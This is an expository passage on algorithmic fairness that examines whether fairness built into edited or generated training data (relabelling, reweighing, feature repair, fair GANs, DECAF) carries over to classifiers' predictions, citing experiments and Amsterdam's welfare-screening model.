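The employer still has the original labels, so it can use them to count the classifier's errors. But auditing error rates takes more data than the earlier audit of parity. For the same margin of 0.05, estimating the TPR gap requires 1,476 people with positive labels in each group, rather than 1,476 applicants with any label. If the employer hires 40% of the women who apply, it needs past decisions on about 3,690 women.

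### Error rates after reweighing and feature repair

Reweighing, by contrast, changes the total weight of hired women, rejected women, hired men and rejected men, but not the mix of attributes within each of these four sets. Every classifier therefore has the same TPR and FPR for each sex on the reweighed data as in the population. In the earlier reweighing example, the rule "accept if Z = 1" accepts 80% of people with positive labels and 20% of people with negative labels in both groups, with or without the weights.

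Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove a general version of this result for label shift, the kind of change that reweighing produces. In their example, a hospital's model predicts a disease that later becomes more common in one group, while patients who have it show the same symptoms as before. They prove that equal opportunity and equalised odds carry over exactly for a fixed classifier. If the model outputs a score, the whole curve of TPR against FPR also stays the same in each group.

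Neither parity nor predictive parity carries over. Predictive parity requires that the same share of accepted people have positive labels in both groups. In the reweighing example, this share is 80% for both groups on the reweighed data, but in the population it is 86% (0.48/0.56) for c+ and 73% (0.32/0.44) for c-.

Asiaee and Aryan also prove that a useful classifier can satisfy parity both before and after such a change only if the changes in the two groups offset each other. Under reweighing, these changes can't offset each other, because reweighing moves the two groups' label shares in opposite directions.

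In Asiaee and Aryan's simulations, the equalised-odds gap stayed at about 0.03 while the parity gap grew from almost zero to over 0.2. They changed only the label shares, so the simulations confirm the formulas but don't show how often real populations change this way. In one simulated case, adjusting the cut-offs for each group to restore parity reduced the parity gap from 0.106 to 0.020 but raised the equalised-odds gap from 0.029 to about 0.15.

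Preferential sampling doesn't preserve error rates. In Kamiran and Calders' example of 40 people, the method duplicates 2 of the 8 people with positive labels in the disfavoured group and drops 2 of the 12 in the favoured group. Suppose a classifier rejects these four people and accepts everyone else with a positive label. The gap in true positive rates is then 10/12 − 6/8 = 0.08 on the original records and 10/10 − 6/10 = 0.40 on the edited ones.

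Feature repair can also produce a TPR gap on the training data that doesn't exist among real applicants. In the test-score example where the company hired everyone with a raw score of at least 70, when given the repaired scores, the classifier accepts all the hired women but only 83% of the hired men. On raw scores, the TPR is 1 for both groups.

### Effects along particular causal paths

Some fairness measures consider only certain routes by which C can affect a decision. Zhang, Wu and Wu, in *Causal Modeling-Based Discrimination Discovery and Removal*, call these path-specific effects and give a formula for the direct one. Applied to a classifier, it is

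Σ P(z | c-) × [h(c+, z) − h(c-, z)]

This is how much women's acceptance rate would rise if the software treated them as men while their other attributes stayed the same.

Counterfactual effects concern people we already know something about. An example is whether the software would have accepted a particular woman if she had been a man and had perhaps chosen a different type of job as a result. *PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) combines path-specific and counterfactual effects in one definition, the effect of changing C along chosen paths among people with given characteristics.

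The effects of C on a classifier's predictions depend on the classifier, the equations for C and Z, and the hidden factors that influence C and Z. Relabelling changes none of these, so path-specific and counterfactual effects are the same in M and M*, even if hidden common causes influence several variables.

One exception in Wu and colleagues' list of measures is the counterfactual error rate, which conditions on the label. For example, it can measure the effect of sex on the software's decisions about women the company hired. Relabelling changes which women are in this group, so the effect can change too.

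An effect can carry over even when the employer can't measure it. Suppose job type influences the decision directly and also through the salary an applicant asks for, and only the salary route counts as unfair. To calculate the unfair effect, we would need to know which job type the same person would choose as a man and as a woman, and nobody can observe both. Zhang and colleagues derive upper and lower bounds for such cases, but the bounds can be very wide. On the Adult data, the indirect effect of sex on income along paths that include education lies between −0.114 and 0.361. Wu and colleagues compute the tightest possible bounds by considering every causal model that fits the observed distribution.

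### Error bias for causal effects

For parity, the error-bias identity connects the gap in the labels to the gap in the predictions. In *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Prediction*, Zhang and colleagues left other measures of discrimination to future work. *PC-Fairness* addresses a different problem, measuring or bounding an effect.

However, a counterpart for the direct effect follows from the formula above. Let e(c, z) be the share of false positives minus the share of false negatives among people with the values c and z. Then h(c, z) = P(L = 1 | c, z) + e(c, z), and substituting this gives

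direct effect on predictions = direct effect on labels + Σ P(z | c-) × [e(c+, z) − e(c-, z)]

The last term is an error bias in which the men's errors are averaged over the women's attributes. The formula requires that every combination of attributes found among women also occurs among men. Other path-specific effects have similar identities with different weights, because each effect is a weighted sum of the probabilities of a positive label.

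In the certificate example, the direct effect of C on the relabelled data is −0.10 and the indirect effect through the certificate is 0.10, so they cancel and give parity. For the classifier's predictions, the direct effect is zero because the weighted error bias is 0.10, and the indirect effect is 0.20. An employer who checked only the labels would therefore be wrong about both effects in the predictions.

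In experiments from the late 2010s, Zhang and colleagues edited the labels until both effects were at most 0.05 and then trained four kinds of classifier. On the Adult data, the effects on the predictions stayed within this limit. On Dutch census records, the direct effect of sex on predicted occupation exceeded it, at 0.059 for logistic regression and about 0.10 for the other three classifiers. The direct effect in the original labels was 0.220.

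Reweighing and feature repair change how attributes are distributed within each group, so they can change causal effects. The direct effect of a rule that ignores C is zero in every population.

### When the original labels are wrong

We have treated the company's original decisions as correct, but they may have been discriminatory. If the company wrongly rejected the ten women and wrongly hired the ten men whose labels the employer changed, the new labels are right. The TPR gap of 0.167 on the original labels then reflects the company's mistakes, and closing it would bring back some of the discrimination.

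Biased labels can make fairness appear to improve as it gets worse. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tests models that mark which pixels of a photo belong to an object. On one dataset, when label corruption increased from 50% to 75%, the gap between groups fell from 11.4% to 10.0% measured against the corrupted labels, but rose from 5.5% to 17.0% measured against clean labels.

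Biased labels also affect training. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found in experiments that changing some of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative had a large effect on error rates, especially for that group. When 20% of those labels were wrong, leaving the group out of the training data gave fairer results than including it.

### Recovering the best classifier from biased records

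If we know enough about how the bias arose, we may be able to undo it. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) assume that the best classifier accepts the same share of each group and disagrees with the unbiased labels at random, at the same rate η in both. Only the records of c- are biased. Its positive records stay in the data with probability β₁ and its negative records with probability β₀. The company then mislabels each remaining positive record as negative with probability ν.

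Let r be the share of c- in the population. With unlimited data, Blum and Stangl prove that the most accurate classifier satisfying equal opportunity on the biased records is the best classifier for the unbiased labels if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₁ − ηβ₀] > 0
(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₀ − η(1 − 2ν)β₁] > 0

Suppose a quarter of the applicants are women, the best classifier has an error rate of 20%, no records are missing, and the company rejected 60% of the women it should have hired. Among women whom the best classifier would accept, only 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% have positive labels. This is less than half, so a classifier trained for accuracy alone would reject every woman. The left-hand sides of the two conditions are 0.36 and 0.66, so both conditions hold, and training with equal opportunity gives the best classifier instead.

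This works for two reasons. First, because the company made its mistakes at random, the women it did hire are a representative sample of those it should have hired. The best classifier therefore has the same TPR on the biased labels as on the unbiased ones, so it satisfies the constraint. Second, a classifier that rejected all women would now have to reject all men too, which would make it too inaccurate on the men, whose labels are correct.

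Equalised odds doesn't work with mislabelled records. Suppose half of the men and half of the women are qualified, and the company mislabels 20% of the qualified women as unqualified. Of every 100 women, 60 then have negative labels, and a perfect classifier accepts 10 of those 60. Its false positive rate is 0.167 for women and zero for men, so a constraint that requires equal rates would rule it out.

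Blum and Stangl also consider parity inadequate, but their counterexample involves removing records. If the only bias is mislabelling, parity works under the same two conditions. The company has in effect relabelled the unbiased records, and relabelling doesn't change a classifier's acceptance rates, so the best classifier still satisfies parity.

Reweighing can correct for missing records or for mislabelling, but it may fail when both occur. Suppose 200 of 800 female applicants are qualified. Two thirds of the unqualified women's records go missing, and the company labels half of the qualified women as unqualified. Of the 400 records left, 100 have positive labels. That is still 25%, the same share as for the men, so reweighing changes nothing. But on these records, a classifier that rejects every woman is as accurate as one that accepts only the qualified women.

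*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) shows that any classifier's TPR on biased labels is a weighted average of its TPR and FPR on the unbiased labels. The weight on the TPR is the share of recorded positives that are correct. In Blum and Stangl's model, every recorded positive is correct, so the TPR doesn't change.

Sharma and Deshpande also extend the recovery result to cases where the best classifier's error rate varies between people. The same two conditions are sufficient as long as that rate never exceeds η and the groups have equal shares of positive labels. They prove a similar result for arbitrary populations and sets of classifiers if the most accurate classifier in the set is fair and robust. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) includes a case study of Blum and Stangl's result for missing records,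 in which the bias is added to data with known labels.

### Recovering the labels themselves

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, assume that the unbiased labels satisfy the chosen fairness measure. They also assume that the decision-makers, given their overall level of bias, stayed as close as possible to the unbiased labels in KL divergence. For parity, this means the decision-makers multiplied the odds of a positive decision by one fixed factor for each group.

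Suppose biased decision-makers halved women's odds of a positive decision. Women with a 50% chance of a positive unbiased label would then get positive decisions 33% of the time. Giving women's positive records a weight of 2/3 and their negative records a weight of 1/3 restores the 50%. But the weights also make some women count more than others, because the average weight is 0.44 for women with a 50% chance of a positive unbiased label and 0.56 for women with an 80% chance.

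Jiang and Nachum prove that training with such weights is equivalent to training on the unbiased labels with a somewhat different mix of people. If the learning method is flexible enough to learn the right probability for each type of person separately, the mix stops mattering as the data grows. But the proven rate is slow. With ten attributes, halving the bound on the error takes 2²⁴, or about 17 million, times as many records. The result is about predicted probabilities, so a classifier that rounds them to yes or no can still have error bias.

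In practice nobody knows the factors, so the algorithm trains a classifier, measures the gap in its predictions on the unweighted training records, adjusts the weights and trains again. For parity, the employer can rely on the final measurement of that gap, even if the assumption about the bias is wrong. For equal opportunity, the right weights depend on the unknown unbiased labels, so Jiang and Nachum use an approximation.

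A 2019 test on images of handwritten digits changed the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2". Ordinary training then gave an accuracy of 88.2% on correct labels, and the method being tested gave 96.2%, close to the 97.9% from training on correct labels. However, the method used the information that 10% of the images should be twos, and an employer doesn't have the equivalent information about applicants.

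*ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) lets users encode in a Bayesian network their assumptions about how unbiased attributes and labels turned into the recorded ones. It then trains a classifier to predict the unbiased labels. This can represent more kinds of bias, but users still have to choose the assumptions.

### Why the records can't settle which bias model is right

Two bias models can fit the same records and lead to different decisions. Suppose a company hired 67.5% of men, and women are as qualified as men on average. The company hired 36% of one type of woman and 72% of a second, equally common type, an average of 54%. If it mislabelled qualified women at random, it missed 20% of them, and the unbiased rates are 45% and 90%. If it instead reduced every woman's odds of being hired by the same factor, the unbiased rates are about 52% and 83%. Both pairs average 67.5%, the same as the men's rate.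 However, the most accurate classifier rejects the first type of woman under the first model, where her rate is 45%, and accepts her under the second, where it is about 52%.

Even the assumption that men and women are equally qualified can't be checked against the company's decisions. Checking it would take other evidence, such as the later job performance of people hired without regard to those decisions.

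Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, therefore calculate the possible values of the true rates without assuming a particular pattern of mistakes. Suppose the company hired 40 of 100 women, and a classifier accepts 32 of those 40 and at least 10 of the other 60. Its measured TPR for women is 0.8, the same as for men. Now suppose the company should have hired ten more women. If the classifier rejects all ten, its true TPR for women is 32/50 = 0.64. If it accepts them all, its true TPR is 42/50 = 0.84. The true TPR would stay at 0.8 only under an assumption like Blum and Stangl's random mislabelling.

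Fogliato and colleagues applied this method to COMPAS, a tool used in US courts to predict reoffending. Its data records only rearrests, so it misses people who reoffend without being caught. In their 2020 analysis, they assumed that an additional 12% of white defendants had done so, which would make the reoffending rates of Black and white defendants equal. Even with equal reoffending rates, the gaps in error rates were larger than in the recorded data for most assumptions about whom the tool had classified as high risk.

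*The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) extends this kind of analysis to other biases and many datasets. It warns that unrealistic assumptions can create a false sense of security, and recommends starting with as few assumptions as possible, then adding more and checking which of them the result depends on.

### Edits and measures

The table assumes that the original labels are correct, that nothing causes C, and that there are no hidden common causes. "Yes" means that every fixed classifier has the same value of the measure in M* and M. "No" means that the values can differ.

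| Edit | Risk difference | TPR and FPR | Predictive parity | Path-specific and counterfactual effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | Yes | No | No | Yes, unless the measure conditions on the label |
| Weights that depend only on group | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reweighing by group and label | No | Yes | No | No |
| Preferential sampling | No | No | No | No |
| Feature repair, with raw inputs in use | No | No | No | No |

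## Experiments with relabelled and repaired records

An experiment on transfer has to compare the gap in the edited training data with the gap in predictions for people with unedited records. With real data, researchers can only estimate the second gap, because they have only a sample of the population. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating the population.

### A population with a known gap

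They started from the Adult census data, with sex as C and income as L. They fitted a causal model to 11 attributes, using a program that infers causal graphs from data, and treated the fitted model as M, which has a risk difference of 0.13. Because they knew the whole model, they could calculate what any classifier would do in the population.

They drew 100 training sets from this population at each of three sizes. After training on 10,000 unedited records, a decision tree, which classifies people through a series of questions about their attributes, made predictions with an average risk difference of 0.138 in the population. The average was 0.150 for a support vector machine, which looks for a boundary between positive and negative cases. Both differences were slightly larger than the one in the labels.

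Next, they edited each training set, once with massaging and once with feature repair. They trained a decision tree on each version and applied random flipping with a threshold of 0.05. For massaging, they also measured the predictions without flipping.

| Records | Massaging: edited data | Massaging: predictions | Massaging and flipping: predictions | Feature repair: edited data | Feature repair and flipping: predictions |
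|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.004 | 0.068 | 0.015 | 0.0002 | 0.092 |
| 2,000 | 0.001 | 0.067 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.095 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.061 | 0.013 | 0.001 | 0.107 |

Massaging left almost no gap in the labels, so nearly all of the 0.061 in the bottom row is error bias. Using twenty times as many records barely reduced it. Flipping removed most of it, as the theorem predicts.

With feature repair, the gap in the predictions was 0.107, not far below the 0.138 from unedited training. The 0.107 figure includes flipping, so the right comparison is 0.013, not 0.061. Zhang and colleagues don't report feature repair without flipping.

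The results vary widely between training sets. The paper follows each average with a variance, where readers would expect a standard deviation. At 10,000 records, the variance for massaging without flipping is 0.0033, which means a standard deviation of 0.057, about as large as the average. If the results roughly follow a normal distribution, massaging alone exceeded the threshold of 0.05 in a little over half of the training sets, and feature repair exceeded it in almost all of them. Massaging with flipping exceeded it in about one training set in 50, or one in seven with 500 records. These results are consistent with the theorem, which allows for a margin above the threshold.

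### A puzzle in the feature repair result

The gap of 0.001 in the repaired data is hard to explain. Feature repair doesn't change the labels, so the label gap should have stayed at about 0.13. In Oldfield and colleagues' tests, it stayed the same on Adult, the COMPAS data (0.135) and a German credit dataset (0.075).

Zhang and colleagues don't say how they calculated 0.001. In an earlier paper, they describe feature repair as deleting C and then changing the other attributes. They may have estimated each person's chance of a positive label from the repaired attributes alone. Those attributes look alike for men and women, so the estimated gap would be close to zero.

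The flipping step balances the classifier's errors, and errors depend on which labels count as correct. If the flipping used the recorded labels, with their gap of 0.13, then an error bias of at most 0.05 implies a gap between 0.08 and 0.18 in the predictions on the repaired records. All three population results for feature repair fall in this range. In that case, the flipping itself could have preserved the gap, so we can't tell how much of the 0.107 comes from training on repaired attributes and predicting from raw ones.

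### Held-out census records

The test in the earlier paper, *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, is cleaner because it involves no flipping. Zhang and colleagues split the real Adult records into training and test sets, edited only the training set, and measured the effects of sex on predictions for the test set. They repeated this with five different splits.

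The experiment measured the direct effect of sex on income separately from the indirect effect through marital status. In the original labels, the direct effect was 0.025 and the indirect effect was 0.175. The limit for each was set at 0.05.

They compared causal relabelling with feature repair and two other methods, local massaging and local preferential sampling, which aim to remove only the part of the gap that a chosen explanatory attribute can't account for. The table gives the results for a decision tree.

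| Method | Direct effect: training data | Direct effect: predictions | Indirect effect: training data | Indirect effect: predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal relabelling | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.049 | 0.042 | 80.6% |
| Local massaging | −0.142 | −0.124 | 0.288 | 0.271 | 76.8% |
| Local preferential sampling | −0.142 | −0.051 | 0.174 | 0.192 | 76.6% |
| Feature repair | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.050 | 0.168 | 81.4% |

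Causal relabelling kept both effects within the limit, in the data and in the predictions. Local massaging did badly, increasing the indirect effect and creating a direct effect in favour of women. It is still informative about transfer, because for both methods that change only labels, each effect in the predictions is within 0.02 of the effect in the edited data.

The other two methods show larger differences. With local preferential sampling, the direct effect differed by 0.09 between the data and the predictions. With feature repair, the indirect effect rose from 0.050 to 0.168, almost back to its value in the original labels. The support vector machine gave 0.167.

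The accuracy figures fit this explanation. A decision tree was right 81.8% of the time when trained on unedited records and 81.4% of the time after feature repair. A classifier that receives raw attributes and makes nearly the same decisions as before would produce both the small loss in accuracy and the large indirect effect.

These results call for some caution. The prediction figures for feature repair appear only in a preprint from November 2016. In the published version, Zhang and colleagues left them out and tested causal relabelling with two more classifiers. The relabelling method stayed within the limit, though sometimes only just, with a direct effect of 0.045 for logistic regression and an indirect effect of 0.050 for a random forest (a combination of many decision trees). The two versions also report different sizes for the Adult dataset, 65,123 records in the preprint and 48,842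 in the published version, even though their prediction figures are identical for the two classifiers they share.

### Whether the new records were repaired

The comparison with feature repair depends on what data the classifier receives when it makes predictions. Neither the 2018 simulation nor the 2017 study repaired new records. The simulation drew new people directly from M, and the 2017 study edited only the training part of its data, so the classifier made its predictions from an unedited test part.

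These experiments test classifiers on raw records after training them on repaired ones. Feldman and colleagues' guarantee for feature repair assumes that the inputs are repaired too, so the experiments don't test the method as its inventors defined it. Neither paper includes a test on repaired records, which would have shown how much of the failure comes from the raw inputs.

### What one census dataset with yes-or-no attributes can show

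A simulated population is useful because its true gap is known, but it satisfies assumptions that real populations may not. Zhang and colleagues generated the simulated M from a model without hidden common causes. The simulation can therefore check the mathematics and show how large error bias typically is under those conditions, but not whether the assumptions hold for real applicants.

The simulated population also differs from the real one. Its risk difference is 0.13, a third smaller than the 0.195 in the real Adult records, presumably because the fitted graph left out some of the connections between sex and income.

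In both studies, Zhang and colleagues reduced every attribute to two values, because otherwise many combinations of values would have had too few records. Age, for example, became a yes-or-no attribute. This has several consequences:

- Many people share exactly the same inputs, and a classifier has to treat them all alike. If such a group has a chance of a positive label close to 50%, a few changed labels can reverse the decision for everyone in it. This may explain why the results for massaging varied so much between training sets.
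- Different learning algorithms tend to find the same rule. In the 2017 study, the decision tree and the support vector machine gave identical effects for both local methods, so they hardly count as two separate tests.
- Feature repair can no longer preserve everyone's rank. A yes-or-no attribute has only two ranks, so the repair has to switch the values of some people and leave others with the same value alone.

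The Adult data also differ from the employer's records because the label is a person's income, which nobody decided in a single act, whereas a hiring record is a decision by someone who may have been prejudiced. Both studies measured feature repair on Adult or on a model fitted to it, so any peculiarity of that dataset would affect both.

### The original experiments with massaging, reweighing and sampling

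Kamiran and Calders had already run a broader set of tests, published in 2011. They kept most attributes in their original form and used three datasets, which were a Dutch census with 60,420 records, a set of 1,994 US communities labelled by their level of violent crime, and Adult. They split each dataset into ten parts, edited nine, trained a classifier on those nine and tested it on the tenth. Each part served as the test part once.

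All their editing methods reduce the gap in the training labels to zero, apart from rounding. Any gap in the test predictions therefore means that the fairness of the edited labels did not carry over.

On Adult, a decision tree trained on unedited records had a risk difference of 0.165 on the test records. Preferential sampling reduced this to 0.033 and lowered accuracy from 86.1% to 84.3%. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each person the most common label among the seven most similar people in the training data, the same method reduced the risk difference from 0.179 to 0.001.

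Preferential sampling thus worked almost perfectly with one classifier and fairly well with another, even though it has no theoretical guarantee.

Massaging and preferential sampling generally gave the best combinations of accuracy and fairness, ahead of reweighing and a simpler form of random resampling. This may be because the two better methods edit borderline records, where a change is most likely to affect the classifier's decision.

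Kamiran and Calders also noticed that massaging seemed to have more effect on future predictions with unstable classifiers, such as decision trees, whose rules change a lot after small changes in the training data. A stable classifier such as naive Bayes is less affected by noise, and it apparently treats some of the changed labels as noise. Both the gap and the accuracy fell further with unstable classifiers than with stable ones.

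A comparison experiment deleted only the protected attribute. For a decision tree, this reduced the gap from 0.349 to 0.179 on the Dutch census, but only from 0.401 to 0.381 on the crime data. On Adult, the gap rose slightly, from 0.165 to 0.167. Proxies can evidently replace the protected attribute more fully in some datasets than in others, which is another reason not to generalise from Adult.

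### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

It is hard to find recent experiments that report both the gap in the edited data and the gap on unedited test records. This matters less for reweighing, because the gap in the edited data is always zero.

*Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025) tests reweighing on artificial data with known biases added. Reweighing came second for fairness in 9 of 16 cases, but the improvement over ordinary training was usually modest. Some risk difference remained in the predictions, and predictive performance fell in every scenario. When the classifier learned continuously from incoming records, reweighing usually improved fairness but was never one of the two best methods.

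Oldfield and colleagues' 2025 benchmark has the most detailed figures for edited data. One method it covers is learned fair representations, which replaces people's attributes with new ones that reveal as little as possible about their group. On the Adult data, this reduced the gap in labels between groups from 0.195 to 0.043, largely by removing positive labels, whose share fell from 24% to under 10%. On the COMPAS data, the share fell from 53% to 3%. On the German credit data, every label became positive, so the gap is zero, but a classifier trained on this data can only learn to accept everyone.

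Oldfield and colleagues plot results for logistic regression predictions on Adult. Reweighing keeps the risk difference closer to zero over a wide range of cut-offs, with similar accuracy. However, their edited Adult file contains all 48,842 records, which suggests that they edited the data before setting aside the test records. For feature repair, this would mean testing on repaired inputs. For reweighing, if the software weighted the test records instead of counting each one once, the gap would look smaller than it is in the population.

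*Where to Intervene?* (2026) compares the same kinds of methods on classifiers trained on artificial records that protect people's privacy. Reweighing produced the most stable and predictable improvements. Learned representations gave the smallest gaps, often close to zero. Oldfield and colleagues' results are a reason to check how many people such a classifier still accepts, because a classifier that gives everyone the same decision also has no gap.

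Sohn and colleagues tested five kinds of classifier on Adult and on two datasets from a US population survey, one about employment and one about public health insurance, with disability as the protected attribute. Their methods included reweighing and a form of relabelling that changes labels at random, with probabilities designed to achieve fairness. For two groups, their fairness measure is the risk difference divided by the overall acceptance rate. For random forests trained on unedited data, it was 0.76 on Adult, 0.58 on the employment data and 0.94 on the insurance data.

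The label-changing method worked well with a boosting model (which adds up many small decision trees) and a support vector machine, but failed clearly with a nearest-neighbour classifier. On the insurance data, stricter settings sometimes reduced both accuracy and fairness. These results fit the theory, which guarantees fair predictions from relabelled data only if the classifier's errors are balanced. A nearest-neighbour classifier bases each prediction on the labels of a few similar people, so random label changes probably affect it more than a classifier that averages over many.

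Reweighing also did better with the boosting model than with the others. Sohn and colleagues' own method achieved slightly better trade-offs overall, but unlike these two methods, it also edits the test records.

### Amsterdam's welfare checks

Evidence from systems in use is scarce. The most relevant case is a model for screening welfare applications in Amsterdam. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes it in detail. The model used 15 attributes to predict which applications needed further investigation. None of them directly recorded gender or ethnic background, but the developers knew that some could be proxies for these characteristics.

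The city measured fairness by wrongful suspicion, the share of all applicants in a group whom the model flags although nothing is wrong. This share is one of the two parts of each group's contribution to the error bias. The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one.

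The city then reweighed the training data. Among past cases that had needed investigation, it gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less, and it did the opposite among cases that had not needed investigation. On the test applications, the two groups now had almost the same share of wrongful flags. The city wrote in the Dutch government's algorithm register at overheid.nl that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

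From June to August 2023, the city used the model on all incoming applications. The bias came back in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants, and women 22% more likely than men. The model also led to more investigations, but they did not find problems at a noticeably higher rate. In November 2023, the city announced that it would shelve the project.

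Reweighing the training data had worked on the earlier test applications, so the edited data alone doesn't explain the failure on live ones. If the population changes, neither the proofs nor an audit on earlier records can rule out such a failure.

Lighthouse Reports found the cause hard to determine. The cut-off for flagging was probably too low, which would explain the number of investigations but not the reversed bias. The applicants may also have changed, which would matter because the city's measure depends on the share of each group's applications that are correct. Suppose the model wrongly flags 30% of correct applications in both groups. If 60% of one group's applications are correct and 80% of the other's, the model wrongly flags 18% of all applications in the first group and 24% in the second. A model could therefore look fair in 2021 and unfair in 2023 without treating anyone differently.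 Chance may also have played a part, since the pilot lasted only three months.

The training data was very different from the applications the model would later be used on. More than half of the training records were labelled as needing investigation, while the city's ordinary process flagged only about 7% of the people it covered. The labels also depended on caseworkers' subjective judgement.

The data behind the investigation are also limited because the city, for privacy reasons, ran the analyses itself and released only totals. It couldn't reproduce its original split into training and test records, and its figures for the reweighed model differ somewhat from those in its own bias report.

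Few other governments have produced even this much evidence. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

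## Experiments with generated training data tested on real records

A publisher can replace the records of real people instead of editing them. A generative model learns the patterns in D and produces artificial records, each with values for C, Z and L. Publishers often do this for privacy, since they can release the artificial records and withhold the real ones, but they can also try to leave discrimination out of the artificial records.

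Training on generated data and testing on real records, which still come from M, is a harder test of transfer than relabelling. After relabelling, C and Z in D* are still a sample from M. Here the generator produces every column, so M* is the generator itself and can differ from M in any equation, including those nobody meant to change.

Most of the experiments use a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into records, and the discriminator classifies records as real or generated. Training continues until the discriminator is little more accurate than chance. In theory, the generated records then follow the same distribution as the real ones.

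### Generators that assign sex at random

*FairGAN* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) adds a second discriminator, which is trained to predict whether a generated person is a man or a woman from the person's label and other attributes. The generator is trained to fool both discriminators.

The FairGAN paper compared its method with an ordinary GAN and two simpler methods. One generates Z and L without sex and then assigns sex at random. The other uses two discriminators, but the one that compares real and generated records is not given sex as an input, so the generator in effect shuffles sex among the records.

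In their 2018 experiment on the Adult data, they used each method to generate five datasets, each as large as the original. They then trained classifiers that do not use sex and measured the risk difference in three ways: training and testing on real records, training and testing on generated records, and training on generated records but testing on real ones. They point out that only the last matters in practice. The table shows the averages for a linear support vector machine.

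| Training data | Gap in the labels | Gap in predictions on the same kind of data | Gap in predictions on real records | Accuracy on real records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.199 | 0.178 | 0.178 | 84.7% |
| Ordinary GAN | 0.180 | 0.134 | 0.171 | 83.6% |
| Sex assigned at random | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.158 | 83.4% |
| Sex shuffled | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.158 | 83.6% |
| FairGAN | 0.041 | 0.037 | 0.046 | 82.2% |

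On real records, the two simpler methods removed only about a ninth of the gap, although they looked almost perfectly fair on the generated data. With the other two classifiers, a decision tree and a more flexible support vector machine, these methods left gaps between 0.151 and 0.160.

The difference arises because other attributes act as proxies for sex, as they did in the association's file with randomised sex. A linear classifier that predicted sex from the other attributes of real people had an average error rate of 15%, compared with 50% for random guessing. One of the Adult attributes has the values "husband" and "wife". The simpler generators reproduced the relationship between such attributes and income, and the classifiers learned it.

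FairGAN did much better, but its results varied widely. Across the five datasets, the gap on real records had a standard deviation of 0.042 for the linear support vector machine, almost as large as the average gap. For the decision tree, the average gap was 0.075 and the standard deviation was 0.064. Someone who generates a single dataset could easily get a gap of 0.09 or more.

It is also unclear why FairGAN works. Xu and colleagues attribute its success to the weak relationship between sex and the other generated attributes, and predicting sex from those attributes had an error rate of 39%. But sex is even less related to the other attributes in records where it is assigned at random, and classifiers trained on those records still discriminated. Discrimination depends on whether the classifier relies on attributes associated with sex in M, and FairGAN does not control this directly.

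One possible explanation is that FairGAN's first discriminator receives sex along with all the other attributes. The generated records for women must then resemble real women's records and also be hard to distinguish from the generated records for men. The generator may achieve this by weakening the attributes most typical of one sex, which are also the strongest proxies for sex. That would be a useful side effect, but the method doesn't guarantee it.

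### Generators that penalise a gap in the labels

TabFairGAN, a similar generator, adds a penalty during training if generated men and women have different rates of positive labels. Eitan and colleagues found the mismatch between fair data and unfair predictions at most penalty strengths, but not at either end of the range. With a weak penalty, the generated data was already unfair, so there was no fairness to carry over to predictions. With a very strong one, the generator collapsed to the most frequent outcome, and a classifier trained on such data treats men and women equally only because it makes the same prediction for everyone.

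The penalty applies only to the average label in each group. As the certificate example showed, equal averages do not stop a classifier from using a proxy.

### Removing arrows while generating

DECAF, the method of van Breugel and colleagues, is designed to control what the classifier learns. It generates each variable in turn from its direct causes in the causal graph. The publisher can therefore remove arrows from the graph when generating the records, using the rules explained earlier, without retraining the generator.

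Their 2021 experiment on Adult measured accuracy by the AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen person with a positive label above a randomly chosen person with a negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. A classifier trained on the original records had a parity gap of 0.180 and an AUROC of 0.807. A classifier trained on generated data, with all the arrows removed that parity requires removing, had a gap of 0.001 and an AUROC of 0.672, which is a loss of 44% of the original classifier's advantage over guessing.

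Van Breugel and colleagues also tested the milder settings, which remove only the direct arrow between sex and income or make an exception for explanatory attributes. These settings preserved more ranking accuracy but left part of the parity gap, as expected from the theory.

A second experiment used real credit records, with discrimination added by lowering the approval chances of one ethnic group. The strength of the bias and the arrow that carried it in the causal graph were therefore known. Generators that simply copied the data passed the bias on to classifiers, while DECAF could remove it by cutting that arrow. This is an easier problem than the Adult dataset, where much of the gap comes from proxies and nobody knows the true graph.

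*[Re] Replication Study of DECAF* repeated both experiments with mixed success. The published code was incomplete, so the replication team had to rewrite or add large parts of it. They reproduced most of the accuracy results for Adult. The fairness results generally showed the same pattern, but the numbers were not comparable with the originals. The replication supports the direction of the Adult result but does not confirm the gap of 0.001.

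The team failed to reproduce the credit experiment, but they had changed its set-up considerably. Their failure therefore does not show that the original result was wrong, though that result still lacks independent support.

### Changing only the women's labels

Krchova, Platzer and Tiwald (2023), in *Strong statistical parity through fair synthetic data*, do not alter the generated attributes. All three worked for MOSTLY AI, a company that sells synthetic data, and used its generator. Their method does not require a causal graph.

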